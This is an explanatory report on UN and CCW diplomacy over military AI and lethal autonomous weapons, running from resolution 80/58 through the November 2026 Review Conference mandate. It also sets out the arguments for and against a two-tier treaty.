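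Governments disagreed on next steps. Some wanted a legally binding framework, some saw no need for new law yet, and others preferred to begin with norms and perhaps turn these into law later. Several asked for a dedicated process, such as an open-ended working group, which any UN member state can join. Others considered a new process inappropriate.

Guterres sided with those who wanted a UN process on military AI. He wrote that states had mostly discussed the subject outside the UN, and that important questions about how the law applies to it remained open. He recommended that the Assembly take "concrete steps" at its next session towards a dedicated and inclusive process covering all military uses of AI.

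### Resolution 80/58

The Netherlands and South Korea's 2025 draft proposed a single three-day meeting, much less than Guterres had recommended, and even that took some negotiating. Cheyenne Ong, an analyst at Singapore's defence ministry, describes the talks in Small Wars Journal's *The UN's (In)formal Exchanges on Military AI* (2026). Several delegations said they could not tell what kind of meeting they were being asked to approve. Few liked a suggestion to hold a series of webinars instead. Delegations also wanted assurances that the meeting would not prejudge their national positions, and one wanted an assurance that it would have no official status. The sponsors settled on the phrase "informal exchanges" because it was broad enough for most delegations.

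The UN does not normally broadcast informal consultations, and this meeting had to produce only a factual summary, which UNODA would write for the First Committee. Governments could therefore speak freely and did not have to agree on anything.

These concessions did not win over the United States or Russia. The General Assembly adopted resolution 80/58 on 1 December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States, which had supported the 2024 text under its previous administration, now voted against, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. The US delegation said the resolution risked leading down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance of AI, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Mexico's separate text on AI in nuclear command and control received much less support in the First Committee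 that autumn, with 115 votes in favour, 8 against and 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*.

### The Geneva exchange of June 2026

The exchange took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. The resolution opened it to the "full participation" of all member and observer states, international and regional organisations, the ICRC, academics, campaigners and companies. Letting so many groups speak carried little risk for governments, since the meeting could not make decisions.

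Many governments from all regions, including China and Russia, took part in the three days of talks, but the United States stayed away. Joris and colleagues add that Israel and most of the big technology companies that supply armed forces did not actively participate. Diplomats therefore did not hear from some of the governments and companies with the most experience of using and building military AI.

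The meeting had thirteen sessions. As scheduled in UNODA's *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), it opened with UNODA introducing the resolution and the Secretary-General's report, and a recorded message from Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs. Participants discussed definitions and the life cycle of military AI, and then nuclear, cyber, biological and chemical risks, unintended escalation, and the gap between advanced militaries and everyone else. Proposals for rules came up on the last day, in the one-hour session 11. Another session dealt with next steps.

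Participants asked what "AI in the military domain" means but did not settle the question. The definition would determine what any later rules cover. Limiting it to systems that armed forces build or buy for combat would exclude a commercial chatbot that a staff officer uses to summarise intelligence reports. A definition that includes everything a soldier might use would also cover the software that schedules dental appointments on a base.

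The sessions on the life cycle covered AI systems from early design to retirement. Netta Goussac, a researcher at SIPRI, spoke on the panel about selling, buying, operating and decommissioning them. Decisions at these stages can determine how much control an officer has later. For instance, if a defence ministry buys targeting software without the right to inspect it, its officers may never find out why the software flagged a particular building.

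Joris and colleagues thought the discussion of data was too narrow. Military systems often rely on facial images, biometric records and patterns of movement that states have gathered through mass surveillance. Delegations mostly treated this information as a technical input, asking whether it was accurate or biased but seldom whether anyone had a legal right to collect it. The three campaigners suggest this was partly because most of the invited speakers were specialists in humanitarian law. Human rights law also applies in peacetime, when armies and companies collect most of the data and do most of the training. Privacy International's *Statement for Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) made the same argument in session 11.

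Many participants warned that AI speeds up combat decisions and leaves people less time to think, which makes both unintended escalation and civilian deaths more likely. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) gives the example of the Maven Smart System, which US forces used to help find targets in Iran between February and April 2026. Most of the discussion was about conventional war, but numerous participants said that people, not machines, must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Vincent Boulanin of SIPRI warned that people could also misuse AI to help produce biological or chemical weapons.

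**Capacity gaps.** Many countries will buy military AI from abroad rather than develop it. In *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction*, Irma Arguello, who spoke at the exchange, warns that these governments may come to depend on the seller to explain a failure, fix it or shut the system down safely. She recommends that governments check suppliers carefully, insist on being able to audit what they buy, and work out in advance how to report incidents. Her brief includes five questions to ask before signing a contract. A government can act on this advice without an international agreement, but it needs trained staff and enough bargaining power to get the terms it wants.

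According to Joris and colleagues, the official sessions dealt almost entirely with states' obligations, and companies' role came up mainly at side events. UNIDIR has since taken up the subject. In October 2026 its director, Geiss, announced consultations with defence technology firms, software developers and investors on voluntary guidelines for industry, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026).

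### Where states split on next steps

Proposals at the exchange ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to information sharing and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. The participants did not reach consensus on any of them. Klare reports that Russia's representative was "adamantly opposed" to binding measures.

Continuing the talks had more support. Most states wanted a new UN process open to every country, and many named an open-ended working group as the obvious choice, according to Just Security. Several thought such a group would need specific tasks, such as confidence-building measures or the design of responsible systems, because the whole subject was too broad. China supported a new process and accused the United States of weak oversight of its AI companies.

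Russia did not object to a dialogue, but it wanted all the big powers to take part and decisions to be made by consensus. It called the summits on responsible military AI "destructive" and said that a small group of countries was using them to impose ready-made solutions. It proposed moving the discussion to the Disarmament Commission, although the United States had just stopped the Commission from working on the subject.

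### The Disarmament Commission, the Conference on Disarmament and the Security Council

The Commission's technology item was meant to produce "recommendations on common understandings related to emerging technologies", and many states had hoped to agree on them in 2026. After the US objection, the Commission met only informally, to discuss its working methods, so it ended the cycle without recommendations on technology.

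Some states suggested in their 2025 replies that the Conference on Disarmament should discuss AI, particularly its links with nuclear weapons. The Conference has not produced an agreement on the subject. It has long been deadlocked, so adding AI to its agenda would be unlikely to lead to rules soon.

The Security Council has given AI more publicity than the other two bodies. It held its first debate on AI in July 2023. On 4 April 2025, it discussed safe and trustworthy AI at an Arria-formula meeting, an informal session where members can hear from outside experts, and it held a high-level debate that September. These meetings put governments' concerns on record but did not create rules for military AI. The Council can bind states in a way the General Assembly cannot, but any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution, and all five have nuclear weapons and advanced armed forces.

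### The votes of autumn 2026

The Netherlands and South Korea submitted a third resolution to the First Committee in October 2026. The committee adopted it on 30 October with 171 votes in favour, six more than the first text had received there two years earlier. Nguyen (2026) reports in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* that the new resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI. This sounds more organised than "informal exchanges", but it is still not a negotiation. The sponsors kept the word "responsible" despite the objections of 2025.

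A separate resolution on autonomous weapons received votes from 163 states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Three weeks after the vote on military AI, the CCW's parties extended their talks to 2028. Governments now have two discussions to follow, and many of the same diplomats take part in both.

### One forum or several

One argument for a single forum is that the same image-recognition software could guide a loitering munition or recommend targets to an officer. If the CCW writes a standard of human control for the munition and the General Assembly writes a different one for the officer, an army could choose the standard it prefers by changing how it connects the software to the weapon. Just Security also warns that scattered talks cause confusion and lose momentum. It favours an open-ended working group with a limited set of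 topics, which could serve as a centre for the other discussions without replacing them all.

A new group would add to the burden on diplomats, however, who in recent years have had to attend UN working groups on biological weapons, cyber security and outer space. The summits on responsible military AI will continue too, with the next in Nairobi in April 2027. Small delegations already struggle to cover all the working groups, and countries that cannot spare anyone for a new one would gain little from its being open to every state.

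The choice was harder in 2026 because the First Committee votes in October, and the CCW's parties were not due to decide on the future of their expert group until November. Many states wanted to know that decision before committing to anything new, while others feared losing another year. The committee went ahead with the dialogue anyway. The CCW talks now run to 2028, so waiting for their result would have delayed the dialogue by at least two years.

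Merging the discussions would probably slow down the more advanced one. The CCW's expert group has a draft text on a fairly narrow class of weapons, while participants in the June exchange were still asking what their subject included. A government that wanted to delay rules on autonomous weapons could insist on settling the wider definition first. For now, separate talks are better, provided governments use the same language on human control in both.

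Ong doubts that the UN is the best place for the wider discussion. She argues that the UN's disarmament bodies are used to restricting weapons, while defence ministries want to adopt AI quickly and will be reluctant to discuss it there. She thinks the ministries may cooperate more readily at defence conferences, on practical matters such as testing. That could improve the systems of the countries that attend, but most of those countries would already trust one another.

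States will have to decide whether any forum they choose works by vote or by consensus. Just Security suggests that a consensus rule might persuade the United States and Russia to take part, because each could block an outcome it disliked. But the Disarmament Commission worked under the same rule and failed. A working group that votes could make recommendations without US or Russian agreement, though neither country would have to follow them.

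## The CCW expert group on autonomous weapons, 2014 to 2026

The CCW's talks on autonomous weapons began as informal expert meetings in 2014 and moved to a formal group of government delegations in 2017. In September 2026 that group agreed on a text that describes these weapons and how states should control them. Two months later the convention's parties had to decide whether to turn it into a treaty, and after a night of redrafting they agreed only to continue drafting.

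### From informal meetings to a drafting mandate

In 2013 the parties told the chair of their annual meeting to convene experts for an informal discussion. Such meetings took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and their reports went to the parties' annual meetings. The parties also hold a larger review conference about every five years, and at the Fifth Review Conference, in 2016, they set up the expert group to continue the work.

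In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles. Among other things, states affirmed that international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, that people remain responsible for decisions to use them, and that policymakers should not describe the technology as if it were human. The principles neither define an autonomous weapon nor ban one. In one round of talks, Russia and the United States objected to treating human control as a critical issue, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*.

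Each time the group's mandate ran out, the parties had to agree on a new one, and they argued mostly about which verbs should describe the group's task. In December 2021 they told the group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (UNODA 2022). In 2023 they asked it to formulate elements of an instrument without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be. A Dutch diplomat called this "a carefully crafted formula" in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* (Dutch Permanent Representation in Geneva).

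The formula allowed governments with opposite aims to work on the same draft, because "elements" could be used in either a treaty or a voluntary declaration. Austria could treat the work as preparation for a treaty, while Russia could take part without conceding that there should be one. The group had to report to the Seventh Review Conference at the end of 2026, so the parties could leave the question of a treaty open for three years.

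### How the rolling text worked

Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired the group through ten days of formal meetings in each year from 2024 to 2026. At the second session of 2024 he put forward a single draft and then kept revising it, so diplomats called it the rolling text. He explained in September 2026 that it combined proposals from governments with the group's earlier conclusions, in a meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

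The chair divided the draft into "boxes", one for each subject, and delegations went through them in turn. Revisions could come quickly, and Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a new version of the first box on 3 September 2025, further suggestions for it on 4 September, and a separate paper with the chair's thoughts on the weapons' critical functions on 5 September.

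The group treated a passage as provisionally agreed once nobody objected to it any longer, and kept disputed words in square brackets. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), has only one pair of brackets, around an introductory phrase about the scope of the convention. The draft therefore appeared almost finished nine months before the group's deadline.

But every agreement was conditional. The December draft opens with the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". This made it easier for delegations to accept a clause early, because they could withdraw consent if they disliked the rest of the package. It also meant that a clause could be dropped on the last day even if nobody had opposed it for months.

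Between sessions the chair held informal online consultations, which did not count towards the ten days. For much of the mandate he met the convention's parties and the observers separately. On 28 May 2025 he brought them together, a change that Varella (2025) welcomed in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. The observers included campaign groups, international organisations and states outside the convention. In January 2026 he took them through his latest changes, as Acheson (2026) describes in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*.

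One of the longer arguments was about the word "lethal", which has been in the group's title from the start. Some states wanted to keep it in the description of the weapons. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* objected that an instrument limited to lethal systems would leave other autonomous weapons unregulated. The December draft kept the word but removed much of its effect by still counting a weapon as a lethal autonomous weapon if an army used it only to injure people or destroy objects.

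In September 2025, 42 states said in a joint statement that they were ready to start negotiating on the basis of the draft. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) describes the statement as a highlight of that session. The parties did not take up the proposal at their annual meeting in November. They skipped the general debate, set the dates for 2026 and finished in 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

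### The text of 4 September 2026

The group adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, on the last day of its last session. The report's conclusions contain the agreed elements, which begin with what the group calls a "characterisation" because it had avoided promising a definition.

Under the characterisation, a lethal autonomous weapon system is a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, and can cause death. The characterisation excludes cases where the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and when to attack it, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

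In the example of the army hunting for a missile launcher near a market town, if an officer picks out one launcher and fires a guided missile at it at noon, the missile falls outside the characterisation, even if its guidance is sophisticated. The loitering munition falls inside it because the software chooses both the vehicle and the moment. The December draft did not contain this exclusion but left room for one. The addition probably reassures armies that their existing guided missiles are not at issue. It may also start arguments about how specific a "specific target" has to be, for instance when an officer selects a column of vehicles and the weapon selects one of them.

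**Prohibitions.** The December draft would have prohibited three uses of autonomous weapons:

- using a weapon that is inherently indiscriminate, causes unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with humanitarian law
- using a weapon whose effects in an attack the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires
- directing a weapon at civilians or civilian objects

All three follow from law that already applies to any weapon, and the final text goes no further. According to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC judged that the group could not agree on the substance of prohibitions and restrictions and only confirmed general principles of humanitarian law.

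In a working paper for the last session, ICRC (2026) recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and limiting the rest to targets that are military by nature, which would allow attacks on a tank but not on a farmhouse that soldiers have occupied. The final text doesn't include the ban on targeting people, or a ban on autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably, which the ICRC says had broad support. A state could therefore build a drone that hunts individual soldiers without contradicting any specific provision in the elements, as long as it could use the drone lawfully.

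**Limits on use.** States should place appropriate limits on the scale of an operation, including the types of targets, how long the weapon operates and over what area. They should be able to stop or disable the weapon where feasible. None of these limits is quantified, so one army could let a munition search an empty valley for ten minutes, another could let it search a province for a week, and both could call their limits appropriate. The December draft was somewhat firmer. It would have confined the weapon to "a defined perimeter" and to military objects, and it called for timely deactivation or a self-destruct mechanism without adding "where feasible".

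**Human control.** The weapon must operate under a responsible human chain of command. The December draft required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". When the chair presented the final text, he spoke of "control and human judgment", and Türkiye used the same phrase. In that order, "human" may describe only the judgement, so a government could argue that a technical control, such as a geographic limit in the software, is enough.

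According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that, in its view, these references create no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and do not require constant, direct control over a weapon at every stage of its use. Another delegation, also transcribed by the United Nations, had insisted on human control on practical grounds, saying that without it investigators might not be able to determine who is legally responsible when an autonomous weapon does something that would otherwise be a war crime.

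**Testing and legal review.** Under the December draft, states were to review the legality of each autonomous weapon, and to do so again after any modification that significantly affected how it finds and attacks targets. They were also to test each weapon in realistic simulations and train its users. Mexico defended the reference to realism on 2 September, arguing that tests should reflect how unpredictable combat is (United Nations, *6th Meeting*, 2026).

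The next day the chair weakened a related duty. States would no longer have to ensure that people understood a weapon's capabilities and limits, only that these could be understood, because understanding is "difficult to ensure". He also reworded several paragraphs to allow for differences in states' legal obligations, as he explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Obligations differ on weapons reviews, for example, because some states have not joined Additional Protocol I. In the final text, states should also guard against bias in data and AI models, and against automation bias in the people who rely on them.

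**Accountability.** The group repeated its 2019 principle that responsibility cannot be transferred to machines. The December draft added requirements for understandable screens and controls, written guidance for personnel, and an effective internal system in each state for investigating and reporting possible violations of humanitarian law.

**Reporting and verification.** Under the December draft, a state would have investigated its own incidents and reported them internally, without having to tell other governments. The draft encouraged states to share their legal review practices voluntarily, with allowance for national security and commercial secrecy. It did not provide for weapons declarations, inspections or a body to receive complaints. The chair's summary of the final text covers the characterisation, the applicable law, human control, risk reduction and accountability, but does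 not mention reporting between states or verification.

### What consensus cost

The clearest concession was a paragraph that the chair removed on 3 September, the day before adoption. Under the December version, states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that they could not use lawfully, though they could keep a minimum number for training and for developing countermeasures.

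The chair deleted the whole paragraph against building or selling unlawful autonomous weapons, explaining that he could not find an acceptable verb. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it is treaty language, and "should" would have suggested that existing legal duties were optional. He left the subject to possible future negotiations, and the remaining text dealt with the use of these weapons. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion.

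Many delegations were nonetheless prepared to accept the draft that Thursday. South Korea thought the group had reached its goal. Switzerland called the text the minimum needed to move forward, and Brazil warned that diluting it further would be "untenable". The United States also praised the text and saw the remaining work as "a technical exercise" of stating the law accurately.

By Friday, opposition from the United States and Russia had led diplomats to doubt that there would be an agreement, according to Le Poidevin (2026), *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*. The Washington Post later reconstructed the day from documents and accounts from three people with knowledge of the talks, and its findings are summarized in a Xinhua dispatch by 谭 (2026), *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*.

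The group met in private, with the UN's cameras off and campaigners excluded. The United States and Russia each had about ten lawyers working on the text, nearly twice as many people as most other delegations had, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes. The two countries succeeded in removing provisions that called for autonomous weapons to operate predictably and reliably, for users to take ethics into account, and for a person to review military targets identified by an AI system before a strike.

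Two of these built on the December draft, which called for "due regard for ethical considerations" and for a person to assess the legal obligations involved in identifying, selecting and engaging targets. The requirement of predictability was added after that draft. Mexico welcomed the addition on the Wednesday of the final week, but it was dropped two days later.

Austria's public account is consistent with the Post's. A week after the adoption, its delegate complained of "important paragraphs deleted" and of fundamental changes that a few delegations had made at the last minute. He did not name the delegations.

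Domestic policy may have influenced the American position. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. The existing directive, from 2023, contains several provisions similar to those the negotiators deleted. The US government had reason not to endorse such provisions in Geneva while it was rewriting its own rules, but the Post's account does not establish that this was the motive.

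Brazil and the others accepted on Friday what they had called unacceptable the day before. They wanted a treaty, and without an agreed text they would have gone to the Review Conference with no agreed basis for further negotiation. Russia saw no need for new restrictions and could accept a failure. Under a consensus rule, a state that can accept failure has a great deal of leverage over those that can't in the last hours of a negotiation.

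The chair called the outcome "a monumental result". Dutch foreign minister Tom Berendsen described it as an important step in regulating these weapons, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Türkiye insisted that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The group had recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. The second recommendation reopened the question that the parties had postponed in 2023.

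On 4 November the United States proposed a non-binding document, which states could update as technology changed and apply without waiting for ratification. On 13 November Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a mandate to negotiate a new protocol within a year. They wanted to settle the remaining disagreements during the negotiation instead of discussing them again first. A third proposal, in the conference's own papers, gave negotiators until 2028.

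| | What the group would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Seven countries | New protocol | Draft for the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Conference paper | New protocol | Draft for the parties' 2028 meeting | 15 a year |
| Adopted decision | Instrument of undecided nature | Report to the parties' 2028 meeting | 10 a year |

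The conference opened on Monday 16 November under a Swiss president, Ambassador Julien Thöni. Russia immediately blocked the agenda, according to Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and they could not formally review how the convention was working, which is the main purpose of a review conference.

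Magnus Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and he clearly favors one, but his account follows the wording closely enough to show how the mandate changed. Early in the week, a clear majority supported the proposal for a protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, its main parts were all in square brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" to "protocol".

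On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol". Few people seemed to know what this meant, since the CCW is already a framework convention. Overnight, treaty supporters gave up one phrase after another. The framework protocol became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements without that presumption.

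At about two in the morning, the draft mandate was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer called for anything binding, but Russia still objected, reportedly to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation had reportedly told others that he had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. The parties adopted that version on Saturday morning.

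### What "elaborate" commits states to

In the conference's final document, CCW/CONF.VII/11, the parties endorse the September elements and tell the expert group to write an instrument by consensus, again without prejudging its nature. The instrument is to set out how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states can put it into practice. The group will also consider whether that law needs codifying or developing further.

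The group will meet for ten days a year, beginning with sessions on 1–5 March and 30 August–3 September 2027. In 2028 it must report to the parties and recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether to adopt it as a binding protocol.

So states have committed to drafting, to reporting by a set date, and to discussing the legal form then, but not to adopting anything. A protocol would need consensus twice, first in the group on its recommendation and then among the convention's parties. It would then bind only the states that joined it. The protocol on blinding lasers, now three decades old, had been joined by 111 of the convention's 128 parties as of May 2026.

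The wording of the new mandate is a small advance on that of 2023. The 2023 mandate gave the group three years to produce elements of an instrument, and the new one gives it two years to produce the instrument itself. 日本時事新聞 considers this a step forward. But the mandate uses the same verb as in 2021, when the parties asked for possible measures and no treaty resulted. The governments that removed "negotiate" in November 2026 will have the same veto in 2028.

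Participants disagreed about how much they had achieved. According to Jurist, Thöni and the Swiss foreign ministry called the compromise a "significant step forward" and pointed out that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke of a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty. Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for a legally binding agreement, and his term was about to end without one.

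The ICRC regretted that the parties had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate, though it saw the week's broad support for negotiations as a strong signal. Campaigners were more critical. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said states had decided it was enough to keep talking while the weapons "enable atrocities". Løvold concluded that governments serious about a treaty would have to pursue it outside the CCW.

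Brazil was one of the seven countries. Its ambassador, Frederico Meyer, blamed diplomats, saying they "are very slow" and that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy," the Associated Press reported.

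## The case for a binding treaty

Austria, Brazil, Mexico and their allies wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons from the November 2026 conference. The aim, according to the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), is to keep the "most unacceptable" ones out of use and to limit the rest without banning them.

In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric jointly called for such rules. They repeated the appeal in August 2026, adding that the technology had moved further ahead of the rules and that scientists and engineers who develop these weapons had raised the alarm. Stop Killer Robots, whose members include Human Rights Watch, wants a broadly similar treaty and argued in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) that one year would be enough to negotiate it.

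### The two-tier approach

Supporters call their design the two-tier approach because it would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict how armies develop and use the others. The ICRC would prohibit two kinds, which Laurent Gisel, the head of its arms and conduct of hostilities unit, described to reporters, according to Larson's *World must rein in autonomous weapons* (2026):

- unpredictable autonomous weapons, whose operators cannot adequately anticipate the effects of the force they use
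- anti-personnel autonomous weapons, which directly target human beings

All other autonomous weapons would stay legal, with limits on the types of targets and on the area, duration, scale and situations of use.

The ban on targeting people would cover how an army uses a weapon as well as how the weapon is designed. The ICRC's *Future generations must be protected from the serious risks* (2024) refers to weapons "designed or used to apply force against persons". *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants to prohibit weapons that target people "whether by design or in practice". Under either wording, an army could not take a drone made to target vehicles and reset it to target people on foot.

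Supporters describe the other prohibition in different ways. Human Rights Watch (2022) would ban weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control, and Human Rights Watch (2024) found that most supporters of a treaty favor a similar ban. The ICRC would ban weapons whose effects users cannot predict. Suppose a munition reliably destroys every military truck on a certain road for a week, and nobody can recall it. Its effects are fairly predictable, so the ICRC's version would probably allow it with a much shorter time limit, while Human Rights Watch's version might ban it.

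The expert group's September 2026 text contains neither prohibition, so supporters would have to win both in the negotiation itself.

### A ship's gun and a drone that hunts people

Once a sailor switches on the Dutch navy's Goalkeeper gun, it can pick out an incoming missile and fire without further approval. It attacks missiles, so the ban on targeting people doesn't apply. The crew know what kind of object it will shoot at and over which stretch of sea, so the gun is hard to call unpredictable.

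The gun therefore falls under the restrictions, and it would already meet most of them. It has one type of target, its range is short, and the crew can leave it off until they expect an attack. The limit on situations would matter most, because a captain in the open ocean could leave the gun in automatic mode, while one sailing beneath a busy airline route might need a sailor to approve each shot. The gun might kill the pilot of an attacking fighter jet, but its target would be the aircraft, and the ICRC's proposals allow attacks on objects that are military by nature, even with people inside.

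A loitering munition that seeks out and attacks people would be illegal. Human Rights Watch (2025) explains that such weapons can identify a target from camera images, radar signatures, heat shapes and other data. If an army gave the munition a profile of a person carrying a rifle and sent it over a small wood for ten minutes, neither the tight limits on time and area nor an excellent test record would make it legal. The profile would also fit a hunter, or a soldier about to surrender.

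If the army replaced that profile with one of a missile launcher, the same drone would move from the prohibited group to the restricted one. Verifying which profile it carried is a separate problem. If an operator watched the video and approved each strike, the drone would fall outside the treaty.

Experts told AFP in August 2026 that there had been no confirmed use of fully autonomous weapons to target people directly, Larson reported. A ban on weapons that do so could therefore still come before they are used, as the ban on blinding lasers did. The restrictions would come after use had begun, since armies already use autonomous weapons against other targets.

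### Should a machine decide to kill?

Guterres said in July 2026 that it is "morally repugnant" for a machine to select a target and take a life without human control and judgement. He objects to how the death comes about, so his objection would stand even if the machine never made a mistake.

A soldier who shoots someone has chosen to kill that particular person and could have held fire. A commander who launches a people-hunting drone decides only that anyone in a certain area who fits a profile may be killed, and a match in the sensor data then determines who that is. In a 2019 statement to the expert group, the ICRC described this as a loss of human agency and a "diffusion of moral responsibility". Campaigners call it "digital dehumanisation".

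Artillery crews rarely see the people they kill either, and a barrage on a map square kills whoever is there. Supporters of the moral argument can answer that somebody still chose that square at that moment, but the difference is one of degree. The argument is most persuasive when a weapon picks out individual people and weak against a gun that shoots down missiles, which is why its supporters propose two tiers of rules rather than a single ban. It will not persuade anyone who judges weapons only by how many people they kill.

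### Legal judgements and the passage of time

The legal argument starts from proportionality, the duty to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Suppose a commander sends a munition to attack a missile launcher when the road beside it is empty, and twenty minutes later a bus stops there. A pilot who saw the bus might call off the attack, but the munition is programmed only to detect a launcher.

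Better software might detect the bus and even estimate the number of passengers, but it would still have to weigh them against the value of destroying the launcher, which depends on the course of the battle. A launcher about to fire on a city matters more than one that has run out of missiles. The ICRC calls these "context-specific judgments" and says humanitarian law requires combatants to make them. It also says users of autonomous weapons probably won't know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where, which makes it difficult to judge the attack in advance.

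The proposed limits on time and area follow from this, because the commander's judgement at launch is more likely to still be correct if the munition strikes soon afterwards and close by. The ICRC accepts that existing law already restricts autonomous weapons, but says the law "does not provide all the answers". For example, no treaty states how long an autonomous weapon may search before someone has to reconsider the attack. Opponents think armies can work this out by applying existing rules.

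### Who answers for a mistake

Suppose the munition destroys an ambulance. The commander relied on good test results. The programmers knew nothing about the operation, and the manufacturer had warned that the sensors work poorly in fog. War crimes generally require intent or something close to it, so a court might find none of them guilty even though all of them contributed. Guterres and Spoljaric fear that accountability will become "increasingly elusive" because it will be harder to establish who was responsible for an error or a breach.

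States agreed in 2019 that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. That principle implies that some person is responsible, but not who. If a treaty set specific limits, investigators could more easily establish whether someone had broken them. For example, if the treaty allowed a weapon to search for one hour and an officer set it to search for a week, the officer would have broken the treaty regardless of what the software did next.

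Investigators would also need records of what the weapon detected and why it attacked. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), the September text lost its references to explainability and traceability, which would have supported keeping such records. The accountability gap mainly concerns individuals, since a state is already responsible under international law for what its armed forces do with any weapon.

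### Spread, speed and a lower threshold for war

Guterres and Spoljaric warned in their first appeal that autonomous weapons may seem to reduce the risk to soldiers and civilians and so make governments more willing to go to war (UN News, 2023). Speed is a second danger, because if two rival navies leave their defences in automatic mode during a crisis, one system might fire at a stray drone and the other might respond before any officer has worked out what happened.

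The third danger is that the weapons will spread. The ICRC expects armed groups and criminal organisations to obtain them, as they have obtained other weapons. Targeting software is easier to smuggle than a warship's gun because it can be copied and may run on a cheap drone.

These risks are forecasts, and remotely piloted drones create some of the same ones because they also keep soldiers out of danger. The two-tier approach would only partly address the risks. Missile defences and vehicle-hunting drones would remain legal, so they could still spread and react to one another in a crisis. Rules on making and selling weapons would do more to stop them from spreading, but the expert group's chair removed the paragraph on that subject in September 2026.

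### Could autonomous weapons spare civilians?

Critics of a ban argue that precise autonomous weapons could save lives. For example, an army that has to capture a trench beside a village might need hundreds of artillery shells, and some would land on houses. Small drones that recognise armed soldiers might kill the same defenders with far less explosive. If a treaty banned the drones, the army would go back to artillery.

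The ICRC replies that the promoters of new weapons often promise more precise and humane warfare, but that the most technologically sophisticated conflicts of recent years have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation". This is a good reason to distrust the promise, but it isn't conclusive, because those conflicts involved many kinds of weapons and the ICRC does not separate the effects of autonomy from the rest. Accuracy also doesn't protect civilians when a weapon selects the wrong target, as a drone might if it can't tell a fighter from a farmer with a rifle.

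The two-tier approach is a better answer to the objection for most weapons, because it would let armies keep precise autonomous weapons that attack vehicles, radars or missiles. The objection then applies only to weapons that target people. Nobody has the data to compare these weapons with artillery, because nobody has confirmed their use. Supporters of banning them rely on the moral argument and the risk of misidentification, and accept that a ban might sometimes rule out the less destructive weapon.

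### Will the definitions go out of date?

Another objection is that a treaty takes years to negotiate and its definitions may not suit the technology that follows. Supporters reply that they define these weapons by what they do without human intervention, whatever technology is inside. The ICRC's definition therefore covers Goalkeeper, even though the Dutch do not count its software as AI. The blinding laser protocol similarly bans laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, without listing types of laser.

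The prohibition on unpredictable systems could also narrow as testing improves. If engineers learn to test a system well enough for its users to foresee what it will do, the prohibition would no longer cover it. States would still disagree about how much testing is enough.

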